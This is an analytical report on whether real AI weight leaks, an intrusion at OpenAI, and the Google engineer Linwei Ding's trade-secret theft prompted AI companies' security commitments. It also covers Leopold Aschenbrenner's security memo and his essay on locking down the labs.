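The journalist Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*, attributed Meta's open release of Llama 2 to the leak. By his account, Meta tried takedowns, found the model all over the web, gave up and "embraced the release". This explains why a company might stop chasing copies of the first LLaMA, but it explains less about why Meta released Llama 2, a new model whose weights had not leaked and which it could have kept to itself.

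Meta was also leaning towards openness before the leak. Touvron and colleagues had trained the first LLaMA only on publicly available data and noted in February that this made the work compatible with open-sourcing. According to the senators' letter, Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta had enough reason for an open release without the leak, though the leak may have hastened it by showing how much outside developers would do with the weights.

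### The Mistral leak of January 2024

Less than a year later, the French company Mistral lost control of a model in much the same way. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests.

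Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The customer had received an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 so that it could quickly start work with a few clients. As with LLaMA, the developer had given the weights to a chosen outsider, and someone on the receiving end had published them.

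Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark by which Mistral could recognise it. Meta apparently had not taken this precaution. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it did not prevent it. Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not try to get the model back. The files were still on the page when VentureBeat published its report.

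There is little sign that the leak changed Mistral's policy. The company made a deal with Microsoft later in 2024, and critics accused it of abandoning openness, but Mensch was still defending an open strategy in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also noted that no large technology company guaranteed Mistral long-term access to AI chips. That gave Mistral a commercial reason to seek partners regardless of the leak.

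Mensch could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and Mistral gave away others of similar quality. A company that sells access to its best model, or that thinks the model could help someone build a weapon, would lose far more from a similar leak.

### The link to weight-security commitments

Unlike the OpenAI intrusion, the leak was public from the first day. It came over four months before Anthropic's post on securing models and more than nine months before OpenAI's framework, so press coverage, the senators' letter and private alarm could all have influenced both documents.

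However, neither company named the leak as a reason in those texts, and Anthropic's later changelogs do not list it either. These omissions are stronger evidence than OpenAI's silence about its own intrusion, because both companies could easily have cited a rival's well-known leak without embarrassment.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the nearest thing to testimony in his newsletter, quoted by CyberScoop, on the Monday after the leak. He wrote that each additional model in circulation raised the odds of someone discovering "a genuinely dangerous feature". He said this was why policy discussions were turning towards controlling the spread of models and of the computers that train them, and he called Meta's approach part of a "race to the bottom". The remarks show that the leak worried a senior person at the company that published the first detailed weight-security advice four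 months later. But he was criticising Meta's decision to distribute a model widely, and he did not connect the leak to Anthropic's own security.

The promises also don't closely match the weakness that the leak exposed. Meta's weakness was that outsiders had copies of the weights, but the companies that later made the strongest promises did not hand out their best models. Vice noted at the time that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their newest models only through their own services. The closest match is the managed interfaces in the first version of Anthropic's framework, which apply to employees the principle that the senators suggested for researchers. But these interfaces are also standard security practice, and Anthropic credited RAND for them.

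The leak could still have mattered as an example. Takedown notices failed to stop the torrent, and volunteers got a model running on laptops in about a week. People who wrote security policies later that year had probably seen this happen, but they could have concluded without it that a stolen file can be copied.

The LLaMA leak therefore rates *timing only* as a cause of stronger weight-security commitments. It would rate higher if someone who drafted a framework said that the leak had influenced the text. Llama 2 gets the same grade as a response to the leak, because the claim that the leak led to it comes from a journalist, not Meta. Llama 2 also loosened control over the weights. The Mistral leak has no grade because no policy change is known to have followed from it.

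## The intrusion at OpenAI in 2023, made public in July 2024

OpenAI kept an intrusion in early 2023 private for more than a year, until the New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024, whereas the LLaMA leak was news within days. By the time of the report, OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework, described some of its defences for model weights, and appointed a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to its board. The news coverage came too late to have prompted those steps, but people at OpenAI who already knew about the intrusion could have pushed for them.

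### The Times report

In the Times article, as reprinted by The Star, two anonymous sources said the hacker stole design details from a staff forum but did not get into the systems that hold the models. The Times did not report how the hacker got in, how long he had access, how much he took or what he did with it.

Besides telling employees in April 2023, executives informed the board, according to two summaries of the Times article, Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) and Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. Both summaries and Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) repeat the Times, so none independently confirms its account. OpenAI did not deny the breach in the replies that the Times printed. Its spokesperson addressed a former employee's criticisms, and its head of security, Matt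 Knight, talked about the company's investment in security.

### The decision to keep it private

OpenAI did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Executives thought the hacker was a private individual who was not working for any government, so they did not treat the theft as a national security matter. The reliability of that belief depended on the investigation behind it, and the FBI could have tested it with legal powers that a company lacks. The executives' other reason was that he had taken no customer data. That is a fair reason not to alarm customers, but it does not affect whether a rival or a foreign state could use the designs.

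The news made some employees fear that China or another adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger national security, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual was little comfort, since a foreign intelligence service could presumably get in wherever a private individual could. One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in a memo to the board that the company was doing too little to prevent such theft.

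The executives could have replied that almost every employee needs a messaging system, while far fewer need access to the machines that hold the weights. A break-in at the messaging system is therefore weak evidence about the security of those machines. The Times found little evidence that the AI systems of 2024 were a significant risk to national security. The loss may well have been small, but it could still have been a good reason to worry about the next attempt.

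### What OpenAI did before the disclosure

In October 2023, six months after the staff meeting, OpenAI reported on voluntary commitments it had made to the White House that July. It said it distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to its partner Microsoft. It also offered rewards of up to $20,000 to outsiders who reported security flaws. Many software companies offer such rewards, though they are a better defense against lone hackers than against foreign states.

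The Preparedness Framework of December 2023 listed limits on access to "algorithmic secrets" among the measures OpenAI might take if a model became dangerous enough. In an update dated 21 May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) said it already restricted its training environments and "high-value algorithmic secrets" to staff who needed to know. OpenAI may have tightened its rules in those five months, or it may only have described old rules for the first time.

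OpenAI made four more security announcements in six weeks that spring:

- On 3 May, in OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), it proposed six measures for protecting AI systems.
- On 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee.
- On 5 June, in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), it described the defences around its training computers.
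- On 13 June, OpenAI (2024) appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, to its board and to the new committee.

OpenAI did not mention the intrusion in any of them. Its 3 May post also described a different kind of attacker, "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims", whereas executives had believed that the hacker was acting privately. If the intrusion prompted that post, OpenAI must have come to share the worried employees' view of what the intrusion meant.

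The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Its members included four directors, one of them chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior staff, including Knight. Former cybersecurity officials would advise it. OpenAI gave as its reason that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. It had given much the same reason a week earlier in the Seoul update, writing that moving to that model would require security that could eventually withstand sophisticated attacks by states.

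Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled OpenAI's AI safety team only weeks before the company announced the new committee. The resulting criticism could also explain why OpenAI wanted a visible safety body that month, but it is a weaker explanation for the cybersecurity advisers.

When OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment, it cited the growing importance of cybersecurity and listed "sensitive model weights" among the things it had to protect. It also hoped he would help it understand how AI could strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and banks. According to Silicon UK, Nakasone had retired from the NSA only in February 2024. OpenAI therefore could not have appointed him much earlier, so the delay between the intrusion and his appointment does not show that they were unrelated.

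OpenAI may have expected the disclosure. Aschenbrenner mentioned a "major security incident" in a podcast interview published in early June, and the Times was gathering quotations for its article that month. Either could have encouraged OpenAI to talk about security in June. But both probably came too late to affect the May announcements, and OpenAI is unlikely to have recruited a general to its board in little more than a week.

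### The controls in the May and June posts

OpenAI's main concern in the May post was that weights have to be online to be useful. Cryptocurrency keys can be stored on a device that never connects to the internet, but a model's weights must be decrypted on a connected machine before the model can answer a customer, and researchers need the weights on their own systems to develop the next model.

OpenAI's first proposal was to keep the weights encrypted until they reach the AI chip. Each chip would have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt the weights for particular chips. A thief who copied the file from storage could not decrypt it on any other chip. OpenAI warned that this technology was only just becoming available for AI chips, and that older versions for ordinary processors had had security flaws.

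The June post describes controls that OpenAI said it already had. An employee who wants access to a sensitive system applies through an internal service called AccessManager. OpenAI's GPT-4 suggests the narrowest permissions that would be enough, and a person checks the suggestion. More than one person has to approve access to stored weights, and the access expires unless someone renews it. OpenAI added that research sometimes requires exceptions to its controls, and that it uses other safeguards to compensate.

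The table lists the main controls from both posts and what each might have done against the forum theft. Some entries are conditional because the hacker's method is not public.

| Control | Status in 2024 | Likely effect on theft from a staff forum |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks on unusual logins | In use for research systems | Could have stopped it, if he used an employee's account and the forum had the same checks |
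| Several approvals for access to weights, with an expiry date | In use | None, since staff use the forum every day |
| Outgoing traffic only to approved addresses | In use for research systems | None, since staff read the forum from elsewhere |
| Attack tests by staff and outside specialists | In use for research systems | Could have found the flaw, if the testers had tried the messaging system |
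| Encryption of weights for particular chips | Proposed | None |
| Running AI systems offline and walling them off from other cloud customers | Proposed | None |
| Data-centre guards, two-person rules and remote kill switches | Proposed | None |
| Audits against security standards written for AI | Proposed | Little, unless the audit covered messaging |
| AI that searches security data for signs of attack | Partly in use | Could have detected it |

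The controls specific to weights would not have helped against this intrusion, and those that might have helped are ordinary good practice that a company would adopt even without a breach. In its June post, OpenAI listed "algorithmic secrets" among the assets it had to protect, but it was describing the security of its research computers, and a secret leaves those computers once a researcher explains it in a chat message.

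Part of the May post fits a different breach at least as well as it fits the forum theft. OpenAI wanted to keep a cloud provider's engineers, or hackers using their credentials, from reaching the weights. It ran its research systems on Microsoft's cloud, and Chinese hackers had used Microsoft's systems to attack US federal networks, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024. OpenAI did not cite that attack either, and the match may be a coincidence.

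### After the disclosure

When the Times article appeared, the committee was 37 days into its 90-day review. OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation" and hiring more people for its round-the-clock security teams.

Of the measures OpenAI announced, segmentation most directly addresses the forum theft. It means dividing information so that each employee can see only part of it. A hacker with one employee's account can read every discussion if all employees can, but only about a tenth of them if ten teams of equal size keep separate forums. The drawback is that researchers no longer see ideas from other teams that might help them.

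The word "expanded" implies that OpenAI already had some segmentation, which is consistent with the Seoul update. The disclosure may have led the committee to ask for more, since over half of the review was still to come. But the committee could have reached that recommendation without the article, because some of its members had known about the intrusion since 2023.

OpenAI also made the committee independent of management. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a model's release until safety concerns were resolved. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also gave the committee oversight of management's decisions about safeguards. These changes gave directors more power to insist on security, though OpenAI did not connect the changes to the breach.

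Once the intrusion was public, OpenAI could have cited it as a reason for stronger security without revealing anything new. Instead, in a report for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented its security spending and the June 2024 post as progress on its voluntary commitments. It described the spending as going towards "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights, a phrase from the White House commitments that it had also used in October 2023. In a later post on security, OpenAI pointed to the rapid advance of its models. A company might still prefer not to credit a hacker, but the omission is stronger evidence that the intrusion was not a reason for the added security than it was in 2023, when the intrusion was still secret.

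### Testimony from inside OpenAI

Aschenbrenner gave the most direct evidence that a breach had consequences inside the company. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a major security incident had prompted him to share his memo with some directors, and that the board had then apparently "hassled leadership about security". The Times took him to be alluding to the forum breach. His "apparently" suggests that he heard about the board's reaction second-hand. He also had a grievance, because OpenAI had since fired him. He did not claim that the board's pressure changed any policy.

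His dates are hard to reconcile with those in the Times. He said he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident, so he must already have been working at OpenAI. But he also said he lost his job just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, so he would have joined no earlier than spring 2023. That leaves almost no time for him to write the memo and for the incident to follow weeks later, all before the staff meeting in April 2023. Patel also described him as a member of the original superalignment team, which OpenAI was still calling new in October 2023.

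OpenAI's vesting terms may have been unusual, Aschenbrenner may have misremembered the order of events, or the Times's sources may have been wrong to place the staff meeting in April. Aschenbrenner may also have meant a different incident. If so, the board's pressure is not evidence about the forum theft, and OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023 that it did not disclose.

Later testimony has not settled what the intrusion changed. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she is right, there is more reason to doubt the explanations OpenAI gave under him.

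### Quiet influence or a minor breach

The dates do not show whether the breach itself influenced OpenAI's security. If it did, the first changes were probably to passwords, forum permissions and monitoring, within weeks of the discovery, and OpenAI would have had little reason to publish them. Posts about AI chips a year later were unlikely to mention such changes, so their absence there is only weak evidence that the breach had no influence.

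However, OpenAI had enough reason to make nearly all of these announcements even if the breach was minor. It had made commitments to the White House, was training a more capable model, and faced criticism over its safety team. The hacker never reached the model weights, and OpenAI's promises about them can be explained without the intrusion.

There is a stronger case that the breach influenced how OpenAI protects design secrets. The hacker took design details, and OpenAI later said that it limited access to such secrets and was dividing up internal information further. But a company worried about rivals would want such limits even without a breach. Anthropic had promised in September 2023 to share its training techniques only with staff who needed them, and it did not cite a breach as the reason.

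The intrusion therefore rates *timing only* as a cause of OpenAI's promises to protect weights, and a weak *supported link* as a cause of the restrictions on design secrets. The second rating is based on the restrictions covering the kind of information that was stolen, because Aschenbrenner may have been talking about another incident.

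## The prosecution of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Court records give far more detail about the theft at Google than anonymous sources gave about the OpenAI intrusion. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions. Ding took designs for the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres, but he was not charged with stealing model weights.

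### Designs for an AI supercomputer

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the centres' hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024.

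The trade secrets in the case concerned the hardware and the software that manages it. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, published after the verdict, describes them as covering:

- Google's Tensor Processing Units, which are chips it designs for AI, and the systems built from them;
- its systems built from graphics processing units, the more common kind of AI chip;
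- software that lets the chips exchange data and makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer;
- the SmartNIC, a network card that speeds up communication inside those supercomputers.

Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters.

None of this would let a thief run a Google model, but it could help someone build a data centre for other models. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

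### How the copying went unnoticed

According to the first indictment, Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this got around Google's data loss prevention system, software for detecting confidential material leaving the company.

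Such software often recognises a confidential document by its label or its origin, and text pasted into a new note has neither. The destination may also have helped, because Google Cloud is the company's own product and uploads to it from Google's network presumably looked more ordinary than uploads to an unknown server.

The controls that AI companies promise for model weights would have done little to stop Ding. Under a cap on outgoing data of 10 megabits a second, as in RAND's example, he could have sent 2,000 pages in less than three minutes, assuming 100 kilobytes a page, and he had almost a year. Requiring a second person's approval would also have done little, because a colleague would probably have let a data-centre engineer read documents relevant to his job.

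In June 2022, while Ding was copying the files, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him the post of chief technology officer. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and took part in meetings there to raise money for the company. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either role.

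According to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), Ding presented Zhisuan in Beijing in November 2023 at the Demo Day of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains start-up founders. In a document from that month, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The presentation exposed Ding. Prosecutors told the jury that Google learned of it in December, found out about the separate company and cut off his network access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). By then, more than 18 months had passed since the first upload and about seven since the last, apparently without an alert from Google's monitoring.

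Ding had finished uploading the files months before two other events, both in December 2023, that often appear in accounts of how he escaped notice. Another Google employee, whom prosecutors described at trial as his former intern, scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. Ding also downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. The files had already left Google's network by then, so Google would have had to stop him much earlier.

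Accounts of his departure differ slightly. The Justice Department wrote that he resigned, but Bloomberg Government reported that Google fired him at the end of December. The Danish site Tweak.dk reported in *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder* that Google took his laptop on 4 January 2024, the day before he planned to leave. He may have given notice before Google fired him.

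### 500 files, 1,000 files or 2,000 pages

Reports of the case give very different figures for how much Ding took, mostly because prosecutors revised their count and changed what they were counting.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First indictment, March 2024 | More than 500 files | Different files with confidential information that he uploaded |
| Superseding indictment, February 2025 | More than 1,000 files | The same kind of file, after further investigation or a fuller count |
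| Prosecutors' opening statement, January 2026 | More than 14,000 files | Everything he transferred to his own account |
| The same trial | 105 documents | Documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| Justice Department after the verdict, January 2026 | More than 2,000 pages | Confidential pages containing the trade secrets |

The last two figures may describe the same material, though the Justice Department did not equate them. If they do, the documents averaged about 19 pages each, which is plausible for technical designs. The 105 documents are the best measure of what the trial was about, because the figure of 14,000 includes whatever else he moved, and the number of files is a poor guide to their value.

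In September 2026, Mint still gave the prosecutors' figure at trial as 500 files, although they had raised it to 1,000 before the trial began.

### Charges and verdict

A grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. The next day, the authorities arrested him at his home in Newark, California, and made the charges public. On 4 February 2025, a grand jury replaced that indictment with a broader one, described in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*. The new indictment divided the trade secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each, making 14 counts in total.

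Under US law, economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. Ding asked the court to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the law does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated it.

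At trial, his lawyers argued that the 105 documents were not trade secrets, and did not base their case on denying that he had copied them. Information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. The defence said that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that one document marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. It compared each document to one piece of a complicated puzzle, worth little without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions of dollars.

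The puzzle argument gives some reason to think that a rival could do little with the designs alone, but less reason to think that the designs had no value. A company with enough money to build a data centre would save time and avoid mistakes if it knew how Google had built its own. The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial.

Ding then asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June 2026 Chhabria rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, 2026). Two weeks later Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

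### The acquittal on espionage

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. His reasoning depended on when Ding had formed his plans. The charged uploads ended in spring 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from later that year, when Ding praised national AI policy to investors and applied to a Shanghai programme that recruits technical talent. His application promised to help China reach an international level of computing power.

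Prosecutors had also argued that Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding planned to give it any trade secrets. At most, Chhabria said, the evidence suggested that by September to December 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria concluded that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government.

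After the verdict, an FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, and people who want protection against state-level attackers could cite the case as an example. Now that the espionage convictions have been overturned, the case is one of an insider who stole for his own start-up. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* similarly describes what remains as a serious but ordinary theft case.

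However, a company planning its security can act on less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It can reasonably worry that a foreign government would obtain designs from a start-up that hoped to sell to that government, whatever the founder intended when he copied them. The case also suggests that such a theft may take little skill. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described the theft in the ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". An amateur kept copying for almost a year, so a professional spy with the same job could presumably do at least as well.

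### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

Chhabria sounded harsher at the sentencing on 1 September, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reported a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported $2,500.

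The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, partly because Ding was the main carer for his eight-year-old son. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* on the Vietnamese news site Soha. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit, but Chhabria thought that too low for the seriousness of the offence. The sentence was still far below the maximum of ten years for each theft count.

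The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the economic espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law covering foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of US trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions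 Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported that people could complete some existing dealings until 19 January 2027.

The State Department cited theft and those who profited from it as grounds for the sanctions, so they do not contradict the judge's ruling on espionage. The sanctions will probably hurt MiraclePlus most, since Ding's lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct. The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and asked for the sanctions to be lifted. China's commerce ministry also objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

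### The timing of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first safety framework in May 2024, about ten weeks after Ding's arrest. The second version followed in February 2025, apparently on or near the day of the superseding indictment. The dates alone could easily give the impression that the prosecution prompted both.

Google had known about Ding since December 2023, before his arrest, so it had more than four months to put any lessons into the first version of Google DeepMind's framework. The case may have influenced that version, but the framework had other likely causes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs, and the Seoul summit took place in the month the first version came out.

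The second pair of dates is even weaker evidence, though it looks more striking. A company needs at least weeks to revise, review and approve a safety policy, so publication on the same day as the superseding indictment counts against the idea that news of the indictment caused the revision. Google might have heard about the new charges in advance, since it was cooperating with the investigation, but the charges mostly put a new legal label on conduct it had known about for over a year. Its security staff would have learned little from them.

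The framework's security provisions follow RAND's scale for protecting weights, but Ding stole documents about data centres, so the theft is also a poor match for them. Even a general promise to guard against insiders would be too broad to link the framework to the theft. A rule on bulk copying from internal documents, or on undisclosed work for other companies, would be a much closer match.

Google is not known to have named the case as a reason for either version. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2024, Google spokesman José Castañeda said the company had strict safeguards against the theft of its secrets and had quickly referred the matter to law enforcement, according to Tweak.dk. After the verdict, Google executive Lee-Anne Mulholland said the company was grateful to the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.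 Neither announced a change in security or mentioned the framework in these remarks.

Google had an unusually good reason not to draw such a link in public, because the prosecution had to show that the company had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. If Google had announced that the theft exposed serious gaps and that it was rewriting its policies in response, Ding's lawyers could have used the announcement to argue that the documents were not trade secrets. The same reason applies while his appeal is pending. Google's silence is therefore weak evidence that the theft had no effect, particularly on internal measures such as the monitoring of work laptops.

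Other companies did not respond to the case consistently. Anthropic added employees to its list of attackers seven months after Ding's arrest. Three months after the superseding indictment, it excluded employees with access to the systems that process weights. Because both the tightening and the loosening followed events in the case, timing alone is weak evidence that the case caused either change.

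The evidence that the Ding case led to either version of Google DeepMind's framework is *timing only*. Google had time to learn from the theft before it published the first version, but neither its known statements nor the framework's focus on weights links the framework to the theft.

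## Warnings from current and former employees

Employees can warn about a security weakness before anyone exploits it, because they know which files they can open and how managers respond to complaints. Between June and September 2024, several former OpenAI employees made such warnings public. Each had seen only part of one company, and the two who spoke most directly about theft had left before OpenAI described its main defences.

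### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom called it helpful. Their attitude changed when, after a security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. He received a formal warning, and he says someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

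The memo is not public, so outsiders have only the short description he gave Patel, which did not identify a particular security flaw. He was not on the security staff, but he knew first-hand how leaders responded to him. He said they called security their top priority but declined to commit serious resources or accept trade-offs for even basic measures.

OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, probably in April, judging by his remark in the interview published on 4 June that a lawyer had questioned him "a bit over a month ago". The company told employees that he had leaked information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning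 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because his team had publicly announced a four-year plan.

OpenAI also said he had been unforthcoming during its investigation, and it objected to his discussing policy with outsiders. But he says the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because it had already warned him over the memo.

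OpenAI told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). Morris also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists, but Aschenbrenner says he sent the document to researchers.

The two sides may partly be describing different things, since a company can object to an employee going over managers' heads without objecting to what he wrote. Patel offered this defence of OpenAI, but added that the board was supposed to check whether the company was following its mission, and that the memo would have helped it do so.

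Patel is a friend of Aschenbrenner's, and the interview did not include OpenAI's side. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz found Aschenbrenner's account troubling if true and complete, but cautioned that nobody knew what it left out. Employers often avoid discussing dismissals publicly, so OpenAI's silence in June is only weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's version.

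### The argument in *Lock Down the Labs*

On the day the interview came out, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays in which he predicted AGI by about 2027. He argued for stronger security in one of them, *Lock Down the Labs*.

He began by arguing that if a company builds a model that can do the work of AI researchers, a country that steals its weights can put copies of it to work at once. He most feared that China would steal such a model just as AI began to improve itself rapidly, which would end the American lead and put both countries under pressure to skip safety precautions.

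He then argued that companies were underestimating the attackers. Intelligence services and other hackers had broken into an atomic weapons programme that was cut off from the internet, and had copied 22 million US security-clearance files. He expected states to spend billions of dollars stealing AI once they understood its importance. Yet he thought AI companies could barely keep out amateurs. By his account, even Google DeepMind, which he guessed had the best security, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

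Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much. He argued that security was still urgent because protecting weights against states requires new hardware and different data centres, which take years to develop and test. In his view, companies had to start immediately if AGI was three or four years away.

He argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner, because companies were already discovering the techniques that AGI would use. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, two years of secrets are worth about a tenfold increase in computing power, and four years about a hundredfold. He estimated that US export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese developers' computing costs. On these figures, stealing one year's techniques would cancel the effect of the controls.

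He thought companies could keep such secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Companies could vet and monitor those people and keep the details from everyone else. Quantitative trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner thought such measures might stop ordinary commercial espionage, but that only a government could help companies withstand an all-out Chinese effort. He cited an unnamed security expert who expected China to succeed even against a private crash programme. He wanted data centres that had no outside connections and were guarded like military bases, security clearances for researchers, and regular test attacks by the NSA or a similar body.

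He also answered the objection that security slows research. He argued that a 10% slowdown might hurt one company against its rivals, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted it. America would keep an advantage from progress at 90% of the old speed, but would have none if everything were stolen. This comparison assumes the best case for his argument, that thieves would take everything without the security measures and that the measures would stop all theft.

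Aschenbrenner disagreed with those who thought the United States would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, arguing that China might build data centres faster. He also thought the size of the lead mattered, since a lead of one or two years would leave time to make AI safe, but one or two months would not.

### Objections to the essay

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind the forecast of AGI by 2027. If the forecast is wrong by decades, companies can improve their protection of weights gradually and don't need a crash programme. The case for protecting techniques depends less on when AGI arrives, because a rival can use a stolen technique in its next model.

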